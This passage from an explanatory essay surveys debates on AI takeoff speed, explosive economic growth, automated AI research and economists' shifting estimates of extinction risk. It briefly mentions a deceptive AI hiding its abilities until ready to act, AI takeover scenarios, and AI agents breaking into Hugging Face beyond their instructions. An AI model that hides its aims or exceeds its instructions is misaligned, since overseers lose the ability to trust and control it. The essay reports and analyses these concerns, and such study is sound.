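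In this model, growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster or end up doing all of them. If they took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would rise from 2 percent to about 5 percent after ten years and to 20 percent after about 24 years.

In a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the speed of automation from the growth of computing power. Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, Clancy's opponent in the debate, relied partly on that report. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades. A commenter who worked at OpenAI noted on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that in Davidson's model, human-level AI in the 2020s almost always means a fast takeoff.

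### The odds in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the whole dispute that summer in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, they called growth explosive if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 30 percent. They gave three reasons to expect this and weighed nine against. The first builds on Hanson's point about ems, that output doubles if firms can make workers as fast as machines. The extra workers also produce new ideas, so output more than doubles. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critic at FAI considered the review useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method.

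In the *Asterisk* debate, Clancy and Besiroglu used a lower bar for explosive growth. It had to reach ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu thought there was about an 80 percent chance that AI would be able to do most or all human tasks this century. If that happened, he put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

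They disagreed mainly about the tasks that machines can't do. Besiroglu argued that even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output by a factor of ten or a hundred. Economists have a standard formula that can check this claim. If machines do a share a of the tasks at almost no cost, and everyone works on the others, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

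Here σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In Clancy's version every task is indispensable, so σ is 0, and automating three quarters of the tasks raises output fourfold. If σ is one half, the same automation raises output sixteenfold.

Growth of 20 percent a year for a decade multiplies output by 6.2. The fourfold gain is therefore too small to count as explosive, however quickly it comes. The sixteenfold gain is large enough if automation takes no more than about 15 years, but spread over a century it adds less than 3 percent a year. So Besiroglu's claim about the size of the gain is reasonable if tasks can partly replace one another, but his forecast holds only if automation is also quick.

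Clancy doubted that automated research would make growth explode quickly. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including robots, raw materials, missing training data, crops that take a season to grow, licences, clinical trials, and customers who want a human teacher or a live concert. Besiroglu replied that researchers short of time could run many experiments at once, launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. He also thought the large profits at stake would create great pressure to change the rules. Clancy found these replies speculative, and pointed out that the products of industries without bottlenecks would become cheap and those industries would shrink as a share of the economy.

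Clancy's best evidence is that automating dock work, assembly lines and calculation did not visibly raise growth. This is much better evidence about gradual automation than about machines that can do everything, which Clancy accepts would create a feedback loop. By the end of their debate, Besiroglu thought any probability of explosive growth between 25 and 75 percent was defensible. Two years later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, still saw "no sign of convergence" among economists.

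### Feedback inside the laboratories

By then some researchers were asking about AI companies alone. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI progress could keep accelerating through better software even if nobody built more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure that loop. Their team includes Halperin, Trammell and Koh, who had worked on interest rates, growth and racing between firms. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with the number of researchers and the computing power held fixed, which requires

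$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\times\varepsilon_R\times\varepsilon_C>1$$

The first term is the return to research. The second, ε_R, is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and the third, ε_C, is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If ε_R and ε_C multiply to 1, the condition reduces to the earlier one, that φ + λ exceeds 1.

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate that ε_C is 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

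For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI made engineers roughly no more productive when the earlier model was released, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. By that estimate, productivity rose 9 percent with each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

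This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and no other change, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, which the loop would already have passed. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23 percent.

The loop could also weaken as it runs. If two steps in training an AI cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. New ideas need testing, and by one estimate 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Some algorithms also help only at large scale, so progress could stall without more chips. An acceleration might then be brief, ending once AI has made the improvements it is good at. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model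 of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples.

METR, where Cunningham works, looked for this in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small improvements. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human work costs $2,500 per percentage point, so people would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000.

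### What the laboratories report

Most evidence on automated research comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Such spending shows that researchers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure what they discover with it.

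In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam used the companies' own figures to argue for caution. He noted that, without human help, OpenAI's models finished only 86 percent of the company's shortest research tasks, those that take a person less than 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed 80 percent of tasks that take people three hours. Anthropic reported that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of its research tasks but completed none autonomously.

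Naam thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a far wider gap than the one between 9 and 15 percent. By Cunningham's rule, a gap that wide would mean AI had made research as a whole only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. That is plausible, because writing code faster speeds up only part of the work.

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. On 5 November METR published contrary evidence, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s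 an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration.

Naam could hardly have seen this in public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone fit a single jump with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying the details could help others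 go faster.

An explosion also requires a self-sustaining loop that keeps raising the pace. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, growth is faster but steady. One figure in METR's report suggests such a loop. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham's rule, a doubling is enough to sustain the loop if the two models are less than about five index points apart. But METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

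METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this. Under Clancy's model, the tasks that only people can do may be a bottleneck, since people still direct the research.

### What an explosion would mean for extinction

Explosive growth would not by itself mean that people had lost control of AI. The growth equation has no variable for whether people control the AI. Hanson expects an economy that doubles every month, yet puts the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI far below 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu list alignment problems among the reasons growth might not explode, which makes sense if firms are slow to hand work to systems they can't trust.

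Agreement about growth would leave most of the dispute about extinction open. If explosive growth carried a 10 percent risk of extinction and slower growth carried none, someone who moved from 15 percent, the middle of Clancy's range, to Besiroglu's 65 percent would raise their estimate of extinction from 1.5 to 6.5 percent. Estimates of the danger differ far more than that, from Hanson's figure to Hendrycks's 80 percent or more.

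A catastrophe would not need explosive growth either, so a forecast of 3 percent growth is only weak evidence of safety. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first in narrow fields such as software and mathematics, while the wider economy hardly changes. An AI could then become dangerously good at hacking before it could run a factory. Some of Clancy's bottlenecks, such as licensing, would slow the economy but not an AI that ignored the law. Others, such as the need for robots and slow experiments, would hinder a takeover too.

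Faster AI progress matters mostly because it leaves less time to prepare. Forethought recommends having strong safeguards in place before AI research is automated. If developers need four years to learn how to control a system that was four years away, doubling the pace of AI progress leaves them two years short, unless AI speeds up the safety work equally. It may not, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, and it is very hard to check whether a capable system is hiding its aims.

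## Who was right in 2008

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI did most AI research, a stage nobody has yet seen. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. Both also made smaller predictions about how people would build AI, and later developments have tested many of them.

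### A score for each claim

In 2023 a pseudonymous reviewer on LessWrong assessed the collected debate, a document of roughly 700 pages that includes the blog posts, the live debate of 2011 and later summaries by both men. Using one document made it harder to select only a person's best or worst predictions. The reviewer kept the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years.

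| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, ems or AI? | Ems, marginally | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Do better methods spread easily between projects? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need vast computing power? | Yes | Probably not | Hanson |
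| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Mostly not | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, but that weighting the questions differently could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Hanson won three of the five questions that the reviewer considered fairly clear, but the two questions about sharing are nearly the same, and merging them makes the score two each.

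Counting wins also ignores how confident each man was. A better measure of how far an event favours Yudkowsky is

$$\frac{P(\text{event}\mid\text{Yudkowsky's view})}{P(\text{event}\mid\text{Hanson's view})}$$

Hanson thought ems only slightly more likely than AI to come first. Suppose he gave ems a 55 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave them 20 percent (both figures are invented). AI coming first was then about 1.8 times as likely (80/45) on Yudkowsky's view, which is a small point in his favour. Neither man gave probabilities for most of the other claims, so nobody can do this calculation for the whole list.

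### Cyc and the value of knowledge

Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, had people enter facts by hand as logical statements, for example that Bob works as an engineer. A program then drew conclusions from them. Hanson admired the size and scope of the database and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood nothing beyond some simple mathematics. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random code to see what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with empty symbols.

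Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. By 2011, Hanson had acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Cyc still had customers in 2023, but the leading AI systems did not use its database.

Hanson's reason for liking Cyc has held up better. He agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. GPT-4 and similar models learned from a large share of everything people have written, although nobody coded that knowledge by hand. Google credited 18 people with work on the data for its PaLM 2 model, more than it credited with work on the architecture.

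Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 taught itself Go in days and surpassed human experts without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly without human knowledge. Go has fixed rules, so a program can produce as many practice games as it needs. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything, was first trained on records of human play.

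Since late 2024, developers have also trained language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. But they still train these models on human text first. So far the evidence on general systems favours Hanson, though less strongly than it did in 2023.

### Simple designs and small improvements

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between him and Hanson. He had not expected such simple designs to produce general abilities, or those abilities to grow so quickly with more computing power. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. The reviewer searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. The debate does contain a related prediction, that an AI able to do a job such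 as biology research about as well as a person could also learn many other jobs. This prediction is about the breadth of an AI's abilities and doesn't imply that its design would be simple.

Events have favored Yudkowsky's view on breadth. Nearly all leading language models use the same network design, the transformer, and a single model can write code, translate and answer questions about law or medicine. In 2025 two systems based on language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Less than a year earlier, many people were still saying that such models could not reason.

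Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how many insights human-level AI would require. Yudkowsky thought it was about ten big insights away, or perhaps only one or two. Hanson thought most useful tools also needed thousands of small ones. The reviewer sided with Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a great many small ways. A commenter objected that the transformer was one simple idea, and that GPT-4 was mostly the same idea with far more computing power.

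The training contest that METR studied in 2026 supports Hanson on this point, because its 82 steps sped up training by an average of only about 4 percent each. But the entrants began with a design that already worked, so the contest can't show how many insights it took to find one.

### Computing power

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about hardware. In the debate, he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. He allowed that a large agency might build AI with huge amounts of hardware, but he expected algorithms to matter more. Hanson wrote that AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods "more vigorously".

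That is a good description of what followed. The revival of neural networks is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Its makers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months, for a total increase of about 65,000-fold.

Several commenters thought the reviewer had been too hard on Yudkowsky. One argued that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008, people would have made fast progress even on the computers of the time. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. The reviewer answered that the models small enough to run on a laptop were much worse than the best ones, and that it can't train them.

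Better algorithms have mattered too. If their efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, ten years of progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result about 59,000-fold, almost as large a change as the growth in hardware from 2012 to 2020. But researchers need a lot of computing power to find and test those algorithms, so the contributions of algorithms and hardware are hard to separate.

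Yudkowsky later said that AI relied on hardware because of researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind if someone knew how to write one. But his view was a poor guide to how AI would develop, because the people who built the most capable systems didn't know how to build them without large amounts of computing power.

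### A basement or an industry

Yudkowsky's typical scenario in 2008 was "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would have some deep new insights, work on them for a while, and produce an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later remarked that AI had come to involve billion-dollar projects. He thought nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008.

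No single company has left the others behind, either. The major releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied came from four companies, and other companies publish models that anyone can download. Hanson had predicted something like this. He thought developers would settle on similar designs, as they do with most technologies, and that similar designs would make improvements easier to share. An improvement to the transformer can now help with text, speech and images.

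His prediction that AIs would share what they had learned is more doubtful. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and they can sometimes combine two models by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that averaging works only if both models started from the same partly trained network, and that companies mostly train new systems from scratch. One of them thought Yudkowsky had been right on this question. Hobbyists do pass on abilities by training a small model on GPT-4's answers, but this is closer to teaching the small model than to copying what GPT-4 has learned into it.

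A close race today is also weak evidence about a takeoff. If AI research became ten times faster, a rival that stayed six months behind the leader would be behind by five years of progress at the old pace. The rival could keep up only if it copied faster too. Outsiders might not notice such a gap, since METR needed access to Anthropic's unreleased models to see that the company's progress had sped up.

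### How fast, and how confident

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, criticised the basement scenario in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). During the debate, Hanson had asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded wrong except at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology (machines that build things on the scale of atoms). He imagined that it would take some years of work to reach a critical point and that the AI would then improve very rapidly. Garfinkel considers even ten orders of magnitude an extreme forecast that needed much stronger support.

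He lists the main reasons Yudkowsky gave:

- A person's genome fits into less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system.
- A small change in architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

In reply to the first point, Garfinkel says that a short program might be enough for a human-level mind but still need an enormous amount of computing power. In that case, hardware would limit progress.

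Garfinkel says that he chose examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, and that he had not read the debate for some years. He also thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some points, and he counts Cyc as a failure for Hanson. He later narrowed his claim, saying that in the 2000s the arguments for a sudden takeoff had too many gaps to justify great confidence. This criticism is fair whether or not a sudden takeoff happens.

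Yudkowsky's forecast is still open. He predicted a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, but starting from a critical point that he never defined precisely, so eighteen years without one don't refute him. He has changed his mind about the years before that point, though. In 2021 he conceded that systems might reach or pass human level in interesting ways without improving themselves, and that the world could stay at that stage for a while, which is much less sudden than the basement story.

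### Two readings of the same facts

The success of large language models is evidence for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models have a simple design and broad abilities, as Yudkowsky's supporters say, and they need enormous amounts of hardware and human writing, as Hanson's say. One of Garfinkel's critics stressed that a few dozen lines of code now produce systems that solve problems in many fields, and was amazed that anyone thought Hanson had been vindicated. Garfinkel answered that he didn't want to defend Hanson's performance as a whole, but that Hanson had been closer on computing power and data.

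Neither man had forecast this combination. Yudkowsky had dismissed large, simple neural networks, and Hanson had praised Cyc, a database that people filled in by hand. A later reader of the 2023 review compared such predictions to astrology, because people still argued about whether they had come true after the evidence was in. The comparison is too harsh for the exchange about Cyc, which was clear enough for Hanson to lose. It is fairer for the claims about "architecture" and "insight", terms the two men never defined precisely enough to settle a bet.

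### Christiano takes over the gradualist side

Hanson's version of gradual change relied heavily on brain emulations ("ems"), so it became less relevant as machine learning advanced faster than emulation. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that the "gradualist torch" had passed to Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff Speeds* appeared in 2018. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

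World output now doubles about every 25 years. Doubling it in four takes growth of 19 percent a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff comes close to what Clancy and Besiroglu called explosive. To see how slow it has to be, suppose that each year's growth, measured in logarithms, is m times the previous year's. The four years before the first one-year doubling then contain a doubling of their own if

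$$\frac1m+\frac1{m^2}+\frac1{m^3}+\frac1{m^4}\ge1$$

This holds if m is no more than about 1.93. At that limit, the economy would take about five years to go from today's growth rate to doubling in a single year. If growth accelerates steadily, a quicker transition would count as fast.

In a section of his essay headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argues that in a slow takeoff, weaker AI changes the economy before superintelligence arrives, so the large effects start sooner. He expects a slow takeoff because someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a useful machine a little earlier. He argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will therefore come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky worked through the section in a discussion that he and Christiano published in 2021.

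Yudkowsky answered that some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, have no useful weaker version that can be scaled up. He added that the step from chimpanzees to humans was quick for evolution. If its last 500 million years were compressed into the history of AI since 1955, the step would take about one year. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies constantly try to make AI more useful and would not leave easy gains unused. Alexander found this convincing enough to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

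Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output would give a warning. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. In either case, a slow takeoff in the laboratory might look sudden in economic statistics, so Christiano's test could miss gradual progress that would give people time to prepare.

Early results are mixed. Someone who reread part of their exchange in 2025 thought Christiano was slightly ahead, because he had expected more investment and revenue before human-level AI and smoother progress in coding. Yudkowsky did better on the Olympiad gold medals, which he had thought more likely than Christiano had. These results concern the period before human-level AI. Christiano says the argument is now mostly about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively into a $300 trillion one, which he considers a different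 question from whether nine people could take over the world.

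## How economists' views have changed since 2023

By 2026 several economists had changed their minds about what AI can do, but fewer had done so about whether it might kill everyone. An economist can revise their view of how capable AI will be, how fast the economy will grow or how likely a catastrophe is without revising the other two.

### Cowen: general AI without a boom

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), Cowen wrote that he thought it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), "seriously". He suggested that readers ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, although simple questions could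 still trick it.

He expected little to happen as a result, calling general AI "not much of a social event per se" because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly. A year later he gave a keynote on the same theme. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks mean that AI would raise annual growth only from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. Jobs and status would change radically, but without mass unemployment. After 20 years, the extra half point would leave the economy about 10 percent larger.

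By the rule in Jones's first growth model, half a point of extra growth would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.08 percent a year, or about 1.7 percent over 20 years. Cowen's forecast of slow growth therefore makes the risk harder to defend, unless he thinks it is tiny or expects large benefits that economic output doesn't measure, such as longer lives.

Cowen's other argument from 2023 was that nobody could stop AI, and he repeated it in The Free Press in August 2026. A friend had asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered, "Not much." An AI-focused hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. Cowen thought one or more AI companies might go bankrupt but the technology would keep developing, as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. This is a good reason to think AI would survive a financial crash, but a much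 weaker reason to think nobody could slow it deliberately, which is what the people who fear AI want to do.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities sooner, and because of his own exams. ChatGPT had earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Under the terms in *AI Bet*, Barnett would choose the AI, it would get one attempt at each exam, and Caplan would grade it as he would a student. He estimated that new technologies end up "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at least 95 percent of the time, and thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

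Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan expressed "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, on his blog Bet On It. He first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam in training, so he gave it the midterm for a new course, for which he had no earlier exams. GPT-4 got the highest mark. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only after touching the wounds. The bet still had almost six years to run, but he already looked likely to lose it.

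In 2026 Caplan still scoffed at the prospect of extinction ("Bah!"), but he accepted that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

Caplan's exam bet is relevant to his view of catastrophe because he used the same kind of reasoning for both. Suppose that in January 2023 someone thought his base rate was equally likely to be a good or a poor guide to AI. If it was a good guide, AI had a 5 percent chance of passing the exams soon, and if it was a poor one, the chance was 50 percent. If AI then passes, the odds become ten to one that the base rate was a poor guide. This doesn't refute his view of extinction, because a machine that passes economics exams may still be harmless. It does weaken his 2016 objection to Yudkowsky about how fast AI would become capable, but not his other objection, that Yudkowsky had not shown AIs were likely to be dangerous.

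### Noah Smith's ten percent

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, revised his view of AI catastrophe. In early 2023 he argued that language models would not destroy humanity. In December 2025 he explained in *My thoughts on AI safety* why he was still not very afraid of superintelligent AI. His tone had changed by 13 February 2026, when Smith (2026) wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was mostly out of its hands.

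He gave his reasons soon afterwards in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. In 2023 he had assumed that a language model could only talk, so it could kill people only by persuading or teaching someone to do it. He had missed that computer code is also a language. A model that writes and runs programs can act without a person carrying out each step, and he expected competition to push companies to remove people from the work wherever that was cheaper.

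He considered several ways this could end in disaster. AI might write nearly all the software that runs farm machinery, and if that software failed after people had forgotten how to program, they could starve. He thought this fairly unlikely, because no company has a monopoly and people could ask another AI to repair the damage. He also thought an army of robots was a distant danger, because robots are still rudimentary. He worried most that a terrorist would remove an AI's safeguards and use it to design and release deadly viruses.

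Smith's estimate of the risk that an independent superintelligence kills everyone hardly changed, so the size of his revision is easy to overstate. Two months after putting the risk of total extinction at 0.1 percent, he told Liron Shapira, the critic of Hanson who now hosts a debate show, that the risk was about 10 percent. The new figure also covers a collapse of civilisation, which he said he might earlier have put at 1 percent and which he expected to leave survivors. The episode's title, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, is correct only if the earlier and later figures count the same outcome.

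His method of reaching 10 percent was also odd. He asked several AI models, whose estimates began at about 1.5 percent, and kept raising considerations until they reached 10. He told Shapira that he could not get them much higher. Since he only pushed them upward, the result is closer to the top of a range than to an independent estimate. He also looked at a 2023 survey of forecasters, whose answers clustered around zero and around 10 percent, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right.

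The danger Smith describes depends heavily on biology, in which he is not an expert. His post cites a test in which o3 answered 43.8 percent of difficult questions about laboratory problems correctly, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities. The test measures knowledge, and someone who knows the right answer may still fail in the laboratory. The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers, disputed Smith's scenario and is quoted by Belshaw in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Smith also consulted GPT-5.2, and its response was that new viruses still need testing in experiments and that extinction by this route was a "deep tail risk".

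Smith told Shapira that he becomes less worried when an AI agent disobeys its user, because a disobedient agent is less useful to a murderer and because society gets a warning from small failures before a large one occurs. His example was fertiliser that can be made into explosives, which the American authorities began to watch closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

Later that year OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR investigated. On 30 September METR's Chris Painter testified to the United States Senate about incidents of this kind, according to the notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. The testimony gives some support to Smith's claim about warnings, although holding a hearing does not put a safeguard in place. The break-in can reasonably lower one person's estimate of doom while raising that of someone who mainly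 fears misalignment, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is an example of what the second person fears.

### Economists who study growth

Smith also reported that Charles Jones had first expected AI's great benefits and great dangers to arrive together, but now thought the dangers would come first. This is Smith's summary of a conversation, and Jones may have put it differently, but the change would matter in the kind of model he uses.

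In the earlier gamble, AI either kills everyone or multiplies consumption by 50. If the wealth comes 20 years after the danger and people discount the future at 2 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 39 to 30 percent with log utility, and from 14 to about 10 percent with γ = 2. The delay also means that people face the danger before AI has made them rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

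Other economists doubted that the gains would be large. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. His forecast is far lower than Cowen's, but it concerns the tasks that AI could profitably take over within a decade and implies nothing about whether a later system would escape control or a terrorist would misuse one.

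Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia studies the possibility that AI transforms the economy. In 2025 he, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which lists safety risks among nine major challenges for economists. So the subject now has a place in the discipline, though the agenda sets out questions and does not show how worried the three economists are.

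In a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, suggested why his profession had been slow to study extinction. He observed that economists are used to analysing recessions, floods and wars, after which output recovers. There is no recovery from extinction. This difference affects economists' evidence as well as their models, because they usually estimate the cost of a shock from what happened after earlier ones.

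Much of economists' concern was still about jobs and company profits. The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, published *A New Kind of AI Worry* after share prices fell. The new worry was that AI could destroy the business models of many established companies, and so hurt investors as well as workers.

### The argument in autumn 2026

Public discussion of extinction from AI became much more common in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of doom. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate on slowing AI down.

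Cowen again asked people who expect a catastrophe to bet on it in the markets. He argued that signs of doom should affect prices well before any disaster, so a successful trade would make their warnings more credible in advance. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* found the demand understandable but hard to meet. Markets were already pricing in milder dangers. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, had more than doubled in six months, partly because of fears about AI-enabled hacking. Insurers, however, were trying to exclude damage by AI from their policies because they had too little evidence to price it.

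That reluctance is a problem for Cowen. In 2023 he argued that nobody can justify probabilities for the long-term effects of AI. If he is right, traders can't justify them either, so market prices that don't reflect a fear of extinction are weak evidence that there is nothing to fear.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) wrote in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people who worry about AI recommend shares such as Nvidia's, and that some also recommend options that pay out if the whole stock market rises sharply.

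Shapira discussed Cowen's question with the writer Robert Wright and calculated that a pessimist could still value shares at 20 times earnings. Such a figure is easy to reach. An investor might want a return of 8 percent, expect profits to grow by 8 percent a year, and put the yearly risk of doom at 5 percent. A share is then worth

$$\frac{1}{0.08+0.05-0.08}=20$$

times its yearly profit. Without the risk of doom, the formula would give an infinite price, so here the fear of doom keeps the valuation within an ordinary range. Shapira thought Cowen had a better case on interest rates.

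### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose research director is the economist Ezra Karger, has directly tested whether argument brings people's views closer together, which statements by a few well-known economists can't show. In the summer of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their estimates. After months of discussion, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about the risk from AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

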